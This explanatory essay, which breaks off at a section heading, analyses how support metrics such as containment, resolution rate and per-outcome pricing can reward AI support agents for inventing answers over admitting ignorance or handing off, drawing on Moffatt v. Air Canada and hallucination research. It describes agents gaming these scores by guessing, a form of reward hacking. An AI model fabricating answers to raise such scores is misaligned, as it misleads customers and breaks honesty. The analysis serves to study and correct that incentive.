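# How customer service metrics can reward AI agents for making up answers instead of admitting ignorance

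## What a support agent can do when it does not know, and why the measure matters

A support agent is an AI system that talks to a company's customers and may look up records or take actions for them. Companies usually judge it by its containment rate (the share of conversations that end without a human operator), its resolution rate (the share the company counts as solved), and its customer satisfaction score, or CSAT (the short rating customers give at the end). Companies can calculate the common forms of these measures without checking whether the agent's answers were true. An agent can therefore score better by giving a false answer that satisfies the customer than by admitting it doesn't know and transferring the customer to a person.

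*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a false answer can cost a customer money. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced bereavement fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, which the chatbot's reply linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

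Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for all of it. He found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate, and he saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts may well reason the same way.

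The case establishes the harm but not that a metric caused it. The decision contains nothing about how Air Canada measured its chatbot, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its answer may have come from a badly written script rather than a language model. Still, the conversation would probably have scored well on customer service metrics, because Moffatt got an answer, believed it and bought two tickets.

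### Four choices at each turn

Suppose a customer wants a refund on a pair of boots. The account shows two pairs, one bought on sale, and the refund policy the agent has looked up covers full-price goods but doesn't mention sale items. The agent has four choices. It can answer, for instance by saying the customer has 30 days. It can ask a clarifying question, such as which pair the customer means. It can admit ignorance by saying it cannot confirm the rule for sale items. Or it can hand off the conversation to an operator.

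The right choice depends on what information is missing. The agent can ask which pair the customer means, and if it is the full-price pair, the agent can then answer. If it is the sale pair, more questions will not help because the customer does not know the rule either, so the only honest options are to admit not knowing or hand off the case.

Designers do not always give an agent all four options. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent in live use that chooses between answering from a help entry, asking for clarification and handing off to a human. It has no separate action for saying "I don't know." If an agent of this kind has asked its question and still lacks the answer, its honest option is to hand off to a human, which lowers its containment rate.

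One reply can combine these choices, for example by giving an answer and also asking a question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which is about models that recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask about it, therefore grades each reply separately for refusing, asking and answering. Once an agent can issue refunds or cancel orders, the sequence of its actions also matters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, and its rubric covers the case where the customer has not specified which order to act on. Asking is correct, and so is listing the possible orders for the customer to pick from. Silently picking one is a failure, even if the agent warns the customer after acting.

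### Fabrication, and what it is not

An agent fabricates when it states a specific claim as fact without support in anything it knows or has retrieved. For example, an agent that has found no policy on sale items and writes "you have 30 days to return sale items" has fabricated, even if that turns out to be the policy.

An agent makes an honest error when it relies on a source that is wrong. For example, it repeats the 30-day refund period from last year's help page, although the company has since cut the period to 14 days. It lies when it tells the customer something its source contradicts, such as that refunds end after 14 days when the current page gives 30. A lucky guess is a fabrication that happens to be true, as when no page gives a refund period and the agent writes 30 days, which is the company's rule.

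The more familiar word "hallucination" divides these cases differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, which leaves out lucky guesses. In the paper's own example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew, and gave three different dates, all wrong. Had one of the dates been right, it would still have been a guess, so lucky guesses belong with the other cases. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test on which a wild guess may earn a point and a blank earns nothing. In customer service, a lucky guess passes even an audit that checks facts, so the agent is rewarded for guessing.

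A company that tracks only customers' reactions cannot tell any of these cases from a well-supported answer, though the cases need different remedies. Correcting the help page fixes an honest error but does not stop an agent from inventing rules where no page exists. The record in *Moffatt* does not show whether an honest error or an invented rule misled the passenger.

### How a business metric reaches the agent's behaviour

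In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Kalai and colleagues showed that this step leads to errors even if the writing contains none, above all on facts with no pattern behind them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur only once, one should expect the model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such one-off details with recurring regularities like grammar, which do not force errors. A shop's rule on sale boots appears in the text once at most, which is a good reason to have support agents look policies up.

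The next stage is preference training, in which people compare two or more responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score responses the way those people would. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many responses, each gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a reward model or any other signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the signals the company takes into account, and explains that their relative weight shapes the finished model.

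A business metric can be one of those signals. It can also affect a model that someone else has finished training. There are four ways this can happen.

Companies often choose between models by A/B test, sending some customers to each. The software company Intercom, which sells a support agent named Fin, compares resolution rates and customer satisfaction in this way, according to OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025). Such a test can favour fabrication even if nobody intends it to. Suppose that each of two models serves 1,000 customers, and that 50 in each group ask something the documents do not cover. One model hands all 50 to operators. The other makes up an answer every time, and 30 customers leave believing it. If the models do equally well otherwise, the one that fabricates has a resolution rate three points higher. In VentureBeat's *Intercom's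 new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, describes a difference of 2% or 3% as very large for a big company. Intercom also checks answer accuracy before any change, according to a customer story from Anthropic, whose models it has used.

Managers can also change an agent's behavior through prompts and settings, without any training. A manager who wants fewer transfers can instruct the agent to attempt an answer before offering one, or can tighten the rules for escalation. In Wu and colleagues' system, counters in the code limit how many times the agent can keep asking for clarification, regardless of the model's output. Customers tire of questions, so there is a decent reason for the limit, but it also takes away one of the agent's honest options. Prompt changes work quickly, which is why OpenAI used one in April 2025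 after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. It changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the effect before it could withdraw the update.

**Training rewards.** In March 2026 Intercom replaced the outside model that wrote Fin's answers with its own, Fin Apex 1.0. Intercom further trained an open-weights model on its customer service data, using reinforcement learning that, according to VentureBeat, drew on real resolution outcomes. Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations already ran on the model. According to VentureBeat, Intercom wanted the model to recognise when an issue is truly resolved and when the customer is still frustrated. VentureBeat's account leaves open the important question of whether the reward counted a customer's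 silent exit as a success.

Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its AI agent, Fin. It charges when the customer confirms that an answer helped, and also when the customer gets an answer and leaves. The price page confirms that this includes customers who leave in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. Intercom does not charge when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, or when Fin makes an ordinary escalation to a human. *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, from the competing vendor Sierra, describes a similar arrangement: clients pay for resolved conversations and, in most cases, pay nothing for escalated ones. Sierra concludes that its incentives and its clients' are aligned, which is true as long as "resolved" means solved. If it means that the customer stopped writing, a vendor earns as much from a made-up answer that the customer believes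 as from a correct one, and nothing from an honest transfer.

### The argument in four premises

The case against these metrics comes down to four premises:

1. The metric reads signs that a believed false answer shares with a true one.
2. Questions, admissions of ignorance and handoffs lower those signs.
3. The metric steers the agent's behaviour.
4. Later costs return too weakly or too late to correct it.

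Premises 1 and 2 concern only the scoring. If they hold, a metric can reward making up answers. The conclusion that the metric causes agents to make up more answers, and to keep doing so, also requires premises 3 and 4.

Premise 1 would fail if customers who got false answers noticed and gave lower ratings, or asked for an operator more often before the conversation closed. The metric would then separate true answers from false ones without any other check. The premise would also fail wherever the company checks the answers. Wu and colleagues report a review of live conversations after launch, which found accuracy of 89.52% for their agent and 79.00% for the system they compared it with. In a review like this, a false answer that the customer believed gets no credit if the reviewers catch it.

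Evidence that honesty scores well on the metric would count against premise 2. Customers might rate an admission of ignorance as highly as an answer, or clarifying questions might raise the resolution rate by leading to the right answer. Fin's billing rules already contain exceptions to the premise. Intercom loses the fee after a clarifying question only if the customer never replies, and when a client company has written a handoff into one of Fin's procedures, Intercom earns the same $0.99 for the handoff as for an answer.

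Premise 3 is the hardest to test from outside. The cleanest experiment would tune one copy of an agent for resolution and another for verified correctness, then count the fabrications in each. Matching counts would be strong evidence against the premise, and some weaker evidence against it already exists. According to figures Intercom gave VentureBeat, Apex 1.0, which was trained on resolution outcomes, hallucinated 65% less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 while resolving more conversations. For its successor, Apex 2.0, Fin's website reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations. So resolution and accuracy can rise together. But a model that uses its documents better will improve on both measures whatever the incentive's marginal effect, and overall rates reveal little about the conversations where no document holds the answer and guessing is rewarded.

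Fifteen months passed between Moffatt's chat and the order to pay $812.02, which supports premise 4. If a customer never discovers the error, or discovers it and gives up, the company sees no cost. Some corrections arrive sooner. Intercom deducts its charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. OpenAI finished rolling out its flattering update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. But all of ChatGPT's users could see that fault at once, whereas a wrong refund rule reaches one customer at a time, and that customer has little reason to suspect it. Premise 4 would fail at a company where complaints, repeat contacts and compensation payments lowered the agent's score early enough for the people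 who choose its model and write its prompts to act on the result.

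## When a score makes guessing the best choice

A support agent's draft answer has some chance, p, of being right. Whether the agent should send it depends on p and on how bad a mistake is compared with a handoff.

Let c_h be the cost of a handoff, which is mostly an operator's time. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong answer, which may include a second contact, compensation or a lost customer. If a right answer costs nothing, sending the draft costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while a handoff costs c_h whatever p is. Answering is therefore cheaper when

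p > 1 − c_h/c_w

The agent should send a draft only if its chance of being right is above the answer threshold, which is 1 minus the cost of a handoff divided by the cost of a mistake. If a handoff costs $6 and a mistake costs $60, the threshold is 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. Sending a draft that is 80% likely to be right costs $12 on average, twice as much as a handoff. At 95%, the average cost falls to $3, so the agent should send the draft.

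The threshold rises with the cost of a mistake. If a wrong opening time costs the company $8, the agent needs to be only 25% sure, but if a wrong fare rule costs $600, it needs to be 99% sure. If a mistake costs less than a handoff, the agent should always answer. The formula also leaves out operators' mistakes. If operators are wrong one time in twenty, a handoff costs $6 plus 5% of $60, or $9, and the threshold drops to 85%.

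### The same choice under a containment score

Now suppose the company scores only whether the conversation needed a human: one point if the customer leaves without an operator, nothing otherwise. Let a_r be the chance that a customer leaves this way after a right answer, and a_w the chance after a wrong one. Answering earns, on average,

p × a_r + (1 − p) × a_w

and a handoff earns 0. If a_w is above zero, answering wins at every value of p, including p = 0, where the agent is certain to be wrong. The answer threshold has vanished.

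In the earlier example of two competing models, 30 of 50 customers left believing an invented answer. If all those answers were wrong, a_w is 0.6. If a_r is 0.9, a draft with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.63 and a handoff scores 0, even though the draft costs the company $54 on average and the handoff costs $6.

The score rises with accuracy only to the extent that a_r exceeds a_w. Raising accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the score from 0.75 to 0.87 and cuts the expected cost of mistakes from $30 to $6. If customers cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, a_r equals a_w and accuracy has no effect on the score.

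An admission of ignorance need not score zero. Some customers, told that the agent cannot confirm the rule on sale boots, will leave without asking for an operator. Let a_n be the chance of that. Answering now beats admitting ignorance when

p > (a_n − a_w)/(a_r − a_w)

provided a_r is larger than a_w. If 30% of customers leave after an admission, the threshold is negative and guessing still always wins. If 70% leave, the threshold is one third. To bring it up to 0.9, 87% would have to leave, almost as many as after a right answer. A company should hardly want that, since those customers have neither an answer nor an operator.

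### What a clarifying question is worth

A question costs an extra turn, c_t, and pays off only if the customer replies. Let r be the chance of a reply and q the chance that the answer is right once the agent has the reply. If an operator follows up with customers who fall silent, asking costs

c_t + r × (1 − q) × c_w + (1 − r) × c_h

Asking is better than a handoff when q is above 1 − c_h/c_w + c_t/(r × c_w), which is the earlier threshold plus a small term for the extra turn. Asking is better than answering immediately when the cost of asking is below (1 − p) × c_w.

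Suppose a customer has two pairs of boots with different refund periods, both in the policy. If the agent guesses which pair the customer means, it is right half the time. Suppose also that asking takes a turn that costs 50 cents, 80% of customers reply, and the agent is then right 97% of the time. Asking costs $3.14 on average, compared with $6 for a handoff and $30 for guessing. It remains the cheapest choice until p, the probability that a guess is right, reaches about 0.95. An agent that can ask a useful question should therefore be surer before answering than one that can only answer or hand off.

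Asking a question can save money even if some customers still need a handoff. Suppose the policy covers only the full-price pair, and half the customers who reply mean the sale pair. The agent answers the first group and hands off the second. Asking then costs an average of $4.82, less than the $6 cost of sending everyone to an operator. If a reply doesn't help the agent, the company pays $6.50 instead of the $6 it would have paid for an immediate handoff.

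The weakest part of this calculation is how it treats customers who go silent. An operator may be unable to reach a customer who has closed the chat, and losing a customer can cost far more than $6. In the two-policy example, asking stops being worthwhile if each silent customer costs more than about $20.

The containment score ranks these choices differently. The table uses the two-policy example and gives no point for a customer who never replies, because that case goes to an operator.

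| Chance the draft is right | Cost of answering | Cost of asking | Cost of a handoff | Containment score, answering | Containment score, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $42.00 | $3.14 | $6.00 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | $30.00 | $3.14 | $6.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | $12.00 | $3.14 | $6.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | $3.00 | $3.14 | $6.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Between roughly 0.38 and 0.95, guessing scores higher but asking costs less. The result depends heavily on how the company counts customers who ignore the question. If it counts them as contained, asking scores 0.91, more than an answer that is certain to be right, so the metric would reward an agent for asking pointless questions.

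### Kalai and colleagues on exams

Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about the tests developers use to compare language models. Their 2025 paper explains why pretraining produces errors and why later training fails to remove them.

The explanation of pretraining errors starts from a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this, because it gives each statement a probability. Statements above a cutoff count as valid and the rest as errors, with the cutoff set at one divided by the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

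error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, which is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the training text.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the pile. An error above the cutoff has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the sorting task, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. Valid statements below the cutoff also add to the bound. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they appear in the training text, and when errors far outnumber truths, most of the low-probability statements it produces will be false.

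A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If the model has never seen the date, it can tell the right answer from a wrong one no better than a coin toss, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches 100%.

Sorting can also fail because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

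Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The bound applies to models that imitate the distribution of their training text. Later training can move a model away from that distribution, so the errors that remain afterward need a separate explanation.

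Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. This holds regardless of how the model works, so it also applies to agents that search documents. When the search finds nothing, a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

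In the notation above, such an exam has a_r = 1 and a_w = 0. Containment is a worse score than the exam's because it gives credit for a wrong answer whenever the customer accepts it, and the exam never does.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this grading was in ten benchmarks behind four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, is the closest to customer service because it uses real user chats. Another model grades the replies from 1 to 10. The rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so admitting ignorance may score lower than a partly false answer. The sample is small and covers only headline rankings. One of the leaderboards belongs to a collection of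 hundreds of tests, some of which count "I don't know" as correct.

The 2026 article shows how this grading can favor a model that gives more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, but deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

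Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when the scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer. A team that selected on accuracy would have discarded the safeguard, and so would a support team that ran an A/B test on containment.

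### Putting the threshold into the score

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to choose a confidence level t and tell the model about it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

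This is the threshold rule for handoffs in different units. If a right answer counts as $0, a handoff as −$6 and a wrong answer as −$60, adding $6 to each and dividing by $6 gives 1, 0 and −9, which are the exam's scores when t = 0.9.

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems, and they list school exams that use or once used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. They also propose stating the penalty in the question and building it into the benchmarks developers already care about instead of creating another hallucination test.

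Stating the penalty matters because how much harm a mistake does depends on the problem, the application and the user. Developers would struggle to agree on one hidden penalty, but their models can all be graded on a stated one, even an arbitrary one. A model has what the paper calls behavioural calibration if it answers when its confidence is above each stated level and abstains when it is below. This is more demanding than reporting confidence accurately, because a model that gives only wrong answers and reports 0% confidence in each has no calibration error but still hallucinates every time.

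### Objections and extensions

The most direct attack on the theory is in Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025). *Incentives or Ontology?* argues that hallucination follows from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and that no reward can remove it. On this view, a transformer continues text according to statistical associations and has no access to the world, so it cannot detect when it lacks the facts. Where its training data are thin, it fills the gap with something plausible. It does not choose to guess, because generating text is all it can do. Ackermann and Emanuilov propose a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

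The weak point is the claim that a model cannot tell when to abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn when to write "I don't know" as a pattern in text. That pattern seems to partly track the model's actual chance of being right. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess every time, it attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred and got only about 9% of those right, compared with 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer without that instruction.

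That signal is far from perfect, and an external check may well work better, particularly for a shop whose rules fit in a database. The architecture may explain why a model produces false answers, but the company still decides whether to install the check and keep it. Each abstention the check forces lowers containment, so a company that watches only containment has a reason to switch it off.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue mathematically that hallucination is inevitable. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define a "truth" that differs from each model's output on at least one question, so every model is wrong somewhere. The proof counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, even a harmless refusal. Kalai and colleagues dispute the general claim of inevitability on the grounds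 that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both positions can hold, because a model that cannot answer every question correctly can still decline to answer some. Mohsin and colleagues also include right-or-wrong grading among the causes of hallucination.

Wei Xing, an academic, accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone would use the remedy. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that a chatbot which often admitted uncertainty would give its users a worse experience. Xing adds that users want confident answers and that checking confidence takes extra computing.

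The point about computing is weak in customer service, where a handoff costs dollars. The whole SimpleQA experiment cost $2,778.56, or roughly three cents a question for each model and scoring rule, including the repeated answers. The point about users is stronger, but it supports the case against these metrics, because if customers prefer confident answers, a score based on their reactions will favour an agent that gives such answers.

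*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study from November 2026, notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of made-up answers, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. The study therefore compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving the fact in both cases, but the honest reply differs. Support agents need the same kind of test. An agent that invents a sale rule may have failed to find the page, or it may have learned that an invented rule scores better than a handoff, and counting fabrications doesn't show which.

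*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that the strength of the incentive to guess depends on the question format. With four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average and always beats abstaining. When the model has to write its own answer, guessing helps only if the model has some information to go on, since a random string is almost never right. By this reasoning, an invented refund rule would score little on an exam, but under containment it scores a_w, which was 0.6 in the example. The paper also cautions that better benchmarks change which models get selected but do not replace training for honesty.

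*I-CALM* (2026) takes the idea beyond benchmarks by stating the payoffs in the prompt of an unchanged model.

### What changes when a customer does the grading

The core of the exam argument also applies to customer service, where one of the difficulties is easier to handle. A company can at least estimate what its own handoffs and wrong answers cost, while benchmark designers have no natural way to set a penalty for mistakes that suits every user.

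Unlike an examiner with an answer key, a company usually has only the customer's behaviour to go on, so it does not know p for a given draft. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) separates the reliability users perceive from a system's actual reliability, but nobody has yet tested whether scores on its questionnaire track actual errors. The paper also distinguishes falsehoods that users notice and discount from those they act on, though both get the same label. Containment does treat them differently, but it can penalise an error that the customer catches and asks an operator about, while rewarding a harmful one that the customer acts on.

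A support agent can also ask the customer a question, which a standard benchmark does not allow. Kalai and colleagues' theory does not cover this case. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. Nothing in the exchange reveals the mistake. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking the user to clarify, though in a support chat that may be the easiest step available.

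Finally, a customer can complain or come back, so a company can revise its scores in a way a benchmark never does. Each customer who spots the error before the chat ends and asks for an operator lowers a_w directly. Later returns help only if the company links them to the original conversation and takes the credit back. If half of the misled customers who left return in time, the value of a wrong answer falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and guessing still beats a handoff. Even if all of them returned, a wrong answer would score zero, as it does on an exam, and any guess with some chance of being right would still beat a handoff. To restore a threshold of 0.9, the company has to make a wrong answer score well below a handoff.

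## Containment and resolution: what is counted as a solved problem

Most customer service measures cannot do that, because they do not record which answers were wrong. Companies commonly use four of them to say how often problems get solved:

- Containment rate = conversations that end without an operator ÷ all conversations
- Deflection rate = conversations that operators would have handled but no longer have to ÷ all conversations
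- First-contact resolution = problems solved during the customer's first contact ÷ all problems
- Resolution rate = conversations that the company counts as solved ÷ all conversations

Containment is the easiest to calculate, because the software already records handoffs. Deflection requires a guess about what customers would have done without the agent. Microsoft, which sells the agent-building tool Copilot Studio, defines deflection as the percentage of requests completed by self-service that human staff would otherwise handle, and adds that each organisation calculates it differently. Some avoid the guess by using the containment formula, as does Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training course for its own agent software. First-contact resolution is an older measure from telephone work. The IRS, the US tax agency, was developing a version that measures the percentage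 of calls in which the operator resolves the taxpayer's issue during the first contact, according to the inspector general that audits it (TIGTA, 2025).

Resolution rate has no standard definition, because each vendor decides what "solved" means and which conversations to include in the total. Suppose 70 of 100 conversations count as solved, and 15 of the others were only greetings or spam. The rate is 70% of all conversations, or about 82% if the vendor leaves those 15 out. Ada's *Resolution rate optimization* describes a change of this kind, which Ada began introducing on 10 November 2026. Zendesk includes small talk in the total, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026).

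### One morning's conversations, scored five ways

Suppose a shoe shop's support agent has ten conversations. The table shows how each one scores under containment, deflection, first-contact resolution and two versions of the resolution rate. One version counts a customer's silence after an answer as success, and in the other, a language model is used to judge whether the chat looks solved.

| What happened | Contained | Deflected | Resolved, counting silence | Resolved, judged by a model | Solved at first contact |
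|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer; customer says thanks | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Right answer; customer leaves | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Right answer; customer leaves, and would otherwise have read the help page | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same again with another customer | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| False answer; customer says thanks and never finds out | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
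| False answer; customer leaves, finds out and reaches an operator in a new chat five days later | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Useless answer; customer gives up for good | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Clarifying question; customer never replies and phones an operator the next day | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Handoff; operator solves the problem in the same chat | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Useless answer; customer asks for an operator, who solves the problem by phone the next day | no | no | no | no | no |
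| **Score** | **80%** | **40%** | **70%** | **60%** | **50%** |

The agent gave four right answers but contained twice as many conversations. The false answer that a customer thanked it for counts as a success in every column except the last, and someone has to know the answer was false to fill in that column. A company that doesn't know which answers were false can estimate first-contact resolution by counting a problem as resolved if the customer doesn't raise it again within a week. Here the estimate would be 70%, because it also counts the customer who never stopped believing the false answer and the one who gave up.

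First-contact resolution is the only one of these measures that gives credit for a handoff. A handoff counts as a resolution if the operator solves the problem on the spot, while a wrong answer that brings the customer back does not. A company that scored its agent this way would rank a successful handoff above a wrong answer, at least when the customer discovered the mistake.

### What counts as contained

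Eight of the ten conversations count as contained, including two with false answers, one with a useless answer and one with no answer. *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate* (Lazzaro, 2026), an article on Ada's website, describes the measure's best-known weakness: a customer who gives up in frustration and closes the chat counts as a success. A customer who leaves believing something false also counts as a success, and is harder to find because nothing in the chat looks wrong.

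A conversation counts as contained unless the agent hands it off to an operator. A clarifying question does not lower the containment rate if the customer ignores it, and neither does an admission of ignorance if the customer then leaves. In the deflection rate for its advanced agents, Zendesk counts every conversation that does not end in escalation, including those that end with the default reply an agent gives when it fails to understand. Containment therefore discourages questions only indirectly, when the customer's reply would show that the case needs an operator. For example, if the customer turns out to mean the sale boots, whose refund rule nobody has written down, asking leads to a handoff and guessing does not.

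Some companies call this measure a resolution rate. On its own help site, Salesforce counts an interaction as a resolution if it ended without a handoff to a human, and as an abandonment only if the customer left before asking a question. If a customer asks a question, gets a useless answer and leaves, the interaction therefore counts as a resolution. Salesforce separately tracks cases in which customers confirm that the agent solved their issue.

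According to Tableau, which belongs to Salesforce, the help site had a resolution rate of nearly 80% over more than a million requests, while support cases fell by 5% as site traffic rose by 2%. These are the company's own figures, and case numbers depend on much besides the agent. But the gap between the resolution rate and the fall in cases is easy to explain if most people who asked the agent a question would never have opened a case. Their requests would then count as containment but not as deflection.

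### Intercom's rules for Fin

Intercom divides Fin's resolutions into two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the customer writes something like "that helped" after Fin's last answer. In an assumed resolution, the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. Intercom gives the following rules for chat and email, with at most one charge per conversation:

| What happens | Counts as resolved | Charge |
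|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms that the answer helped | yes | $0.99 |
| Customer gets an answer and leaves, satisfied or not | yes | $0.99 |
| Customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | no longer | deducted |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | no | none |
| Fin says it has no answer and an operator steps in | no | none |
| Fin hands off under its default or company-wide rules | no | none |
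| Fin hands off as a step in a Procedure | no | $0.99 |

A Procedure is a set of instructions that a client company writes for a particular kind of case, such as damaged boots. Intercom charges a fee for handoffs made under a Procedure, which removes its financial reason to avoid them, but only in cases the client has foreseen. An agent is most likely to lack an answer in cases nobody foresaw, and Intercom still earns nothing for handing those off.

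The fee for Procedure handoffs also doesn't change Fin's resolution rate, which Intercom still defines as the share of conversations resolved without human involvement. A manager who watches that rate sees a Procedure handoff as a failure, even though Intercom charges for it.

The deduction does not cover a customer who phones or opens a new chat instead of returning to the original one. For clients that run Fin on another company's helpdesk software, a conversation counts as an assumed resolution if the customer is silent for 24 hours after Fin's last reply. Jake Moffatt applied for his refund six days after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him, so under a rule like this his chat would have counted as resolved for five days by the time he applied.

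Two of Intercom's less prominent rules broaden the definition of a resolution further. A client can set Fin to collect information before transferring a customer to a person. If a customer who has already had an answer asks for a person, then stops replying instead of supplying the information, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Over the phone, where an outcome costs $1.99, a resolution requires a question, at least one answer and the end of the call for any reason, so a dropped call can qualify.

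### What silence proves

Suppose an agent answers 100 customers and gets 70 answers right. Customers fall silent after 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the rest write again to say that they need more help. The number of assumed resolutions is

(70 × 0.8) + (30 × 0.5) = 56 + 15 = 71

Fifteen of those 71 customers, or about 21%, have a wrong answer.

A customer's silence is some evidence that the answer was right. Here customers are 1.6 times as likely to fall silent after a right answer as after a wrong one, so silence lowers the chance of error from 30% to 21%. The strength of this evidence depends on how differently customers react to right and wrong answers. If only 10% fell silent after a wrong answer, about 5% of assumed resolutions would be wrong. If 80% did, the same share as after a right answer, silence would be no evidence of a right answer and the error rate would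 stay at 30%.

An average also hides the questions where a customer's silence is least informative about whether the answer was right. Suppose the agent guesses on 100 questions that the company's documents do not cover, and is right one time in ten. If customers react as before, 53 conversations become assumed resolutions, and 45 of those (85%) contain wrong answers.

Suppose the first agent learns to recognise 20 of its 30 wrong answers before sending them and hands those customers to an operator. It still gives 70 right answers, but only 10 wrong ones. Assumed resolutions fall from 71 to 61, and the share based on wrong answers falls from 21% to 8%. The agent misleads a third as many people, but its resolution rate drops by ten percentage points.

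Counting only confirmed resolutions would help a little. It would exclude customers who gave up, because they don't write "thanks", but customers who believe a false answer may be as likely to write it as those who got a correct one.

### Vendors that use a model to judge resolution

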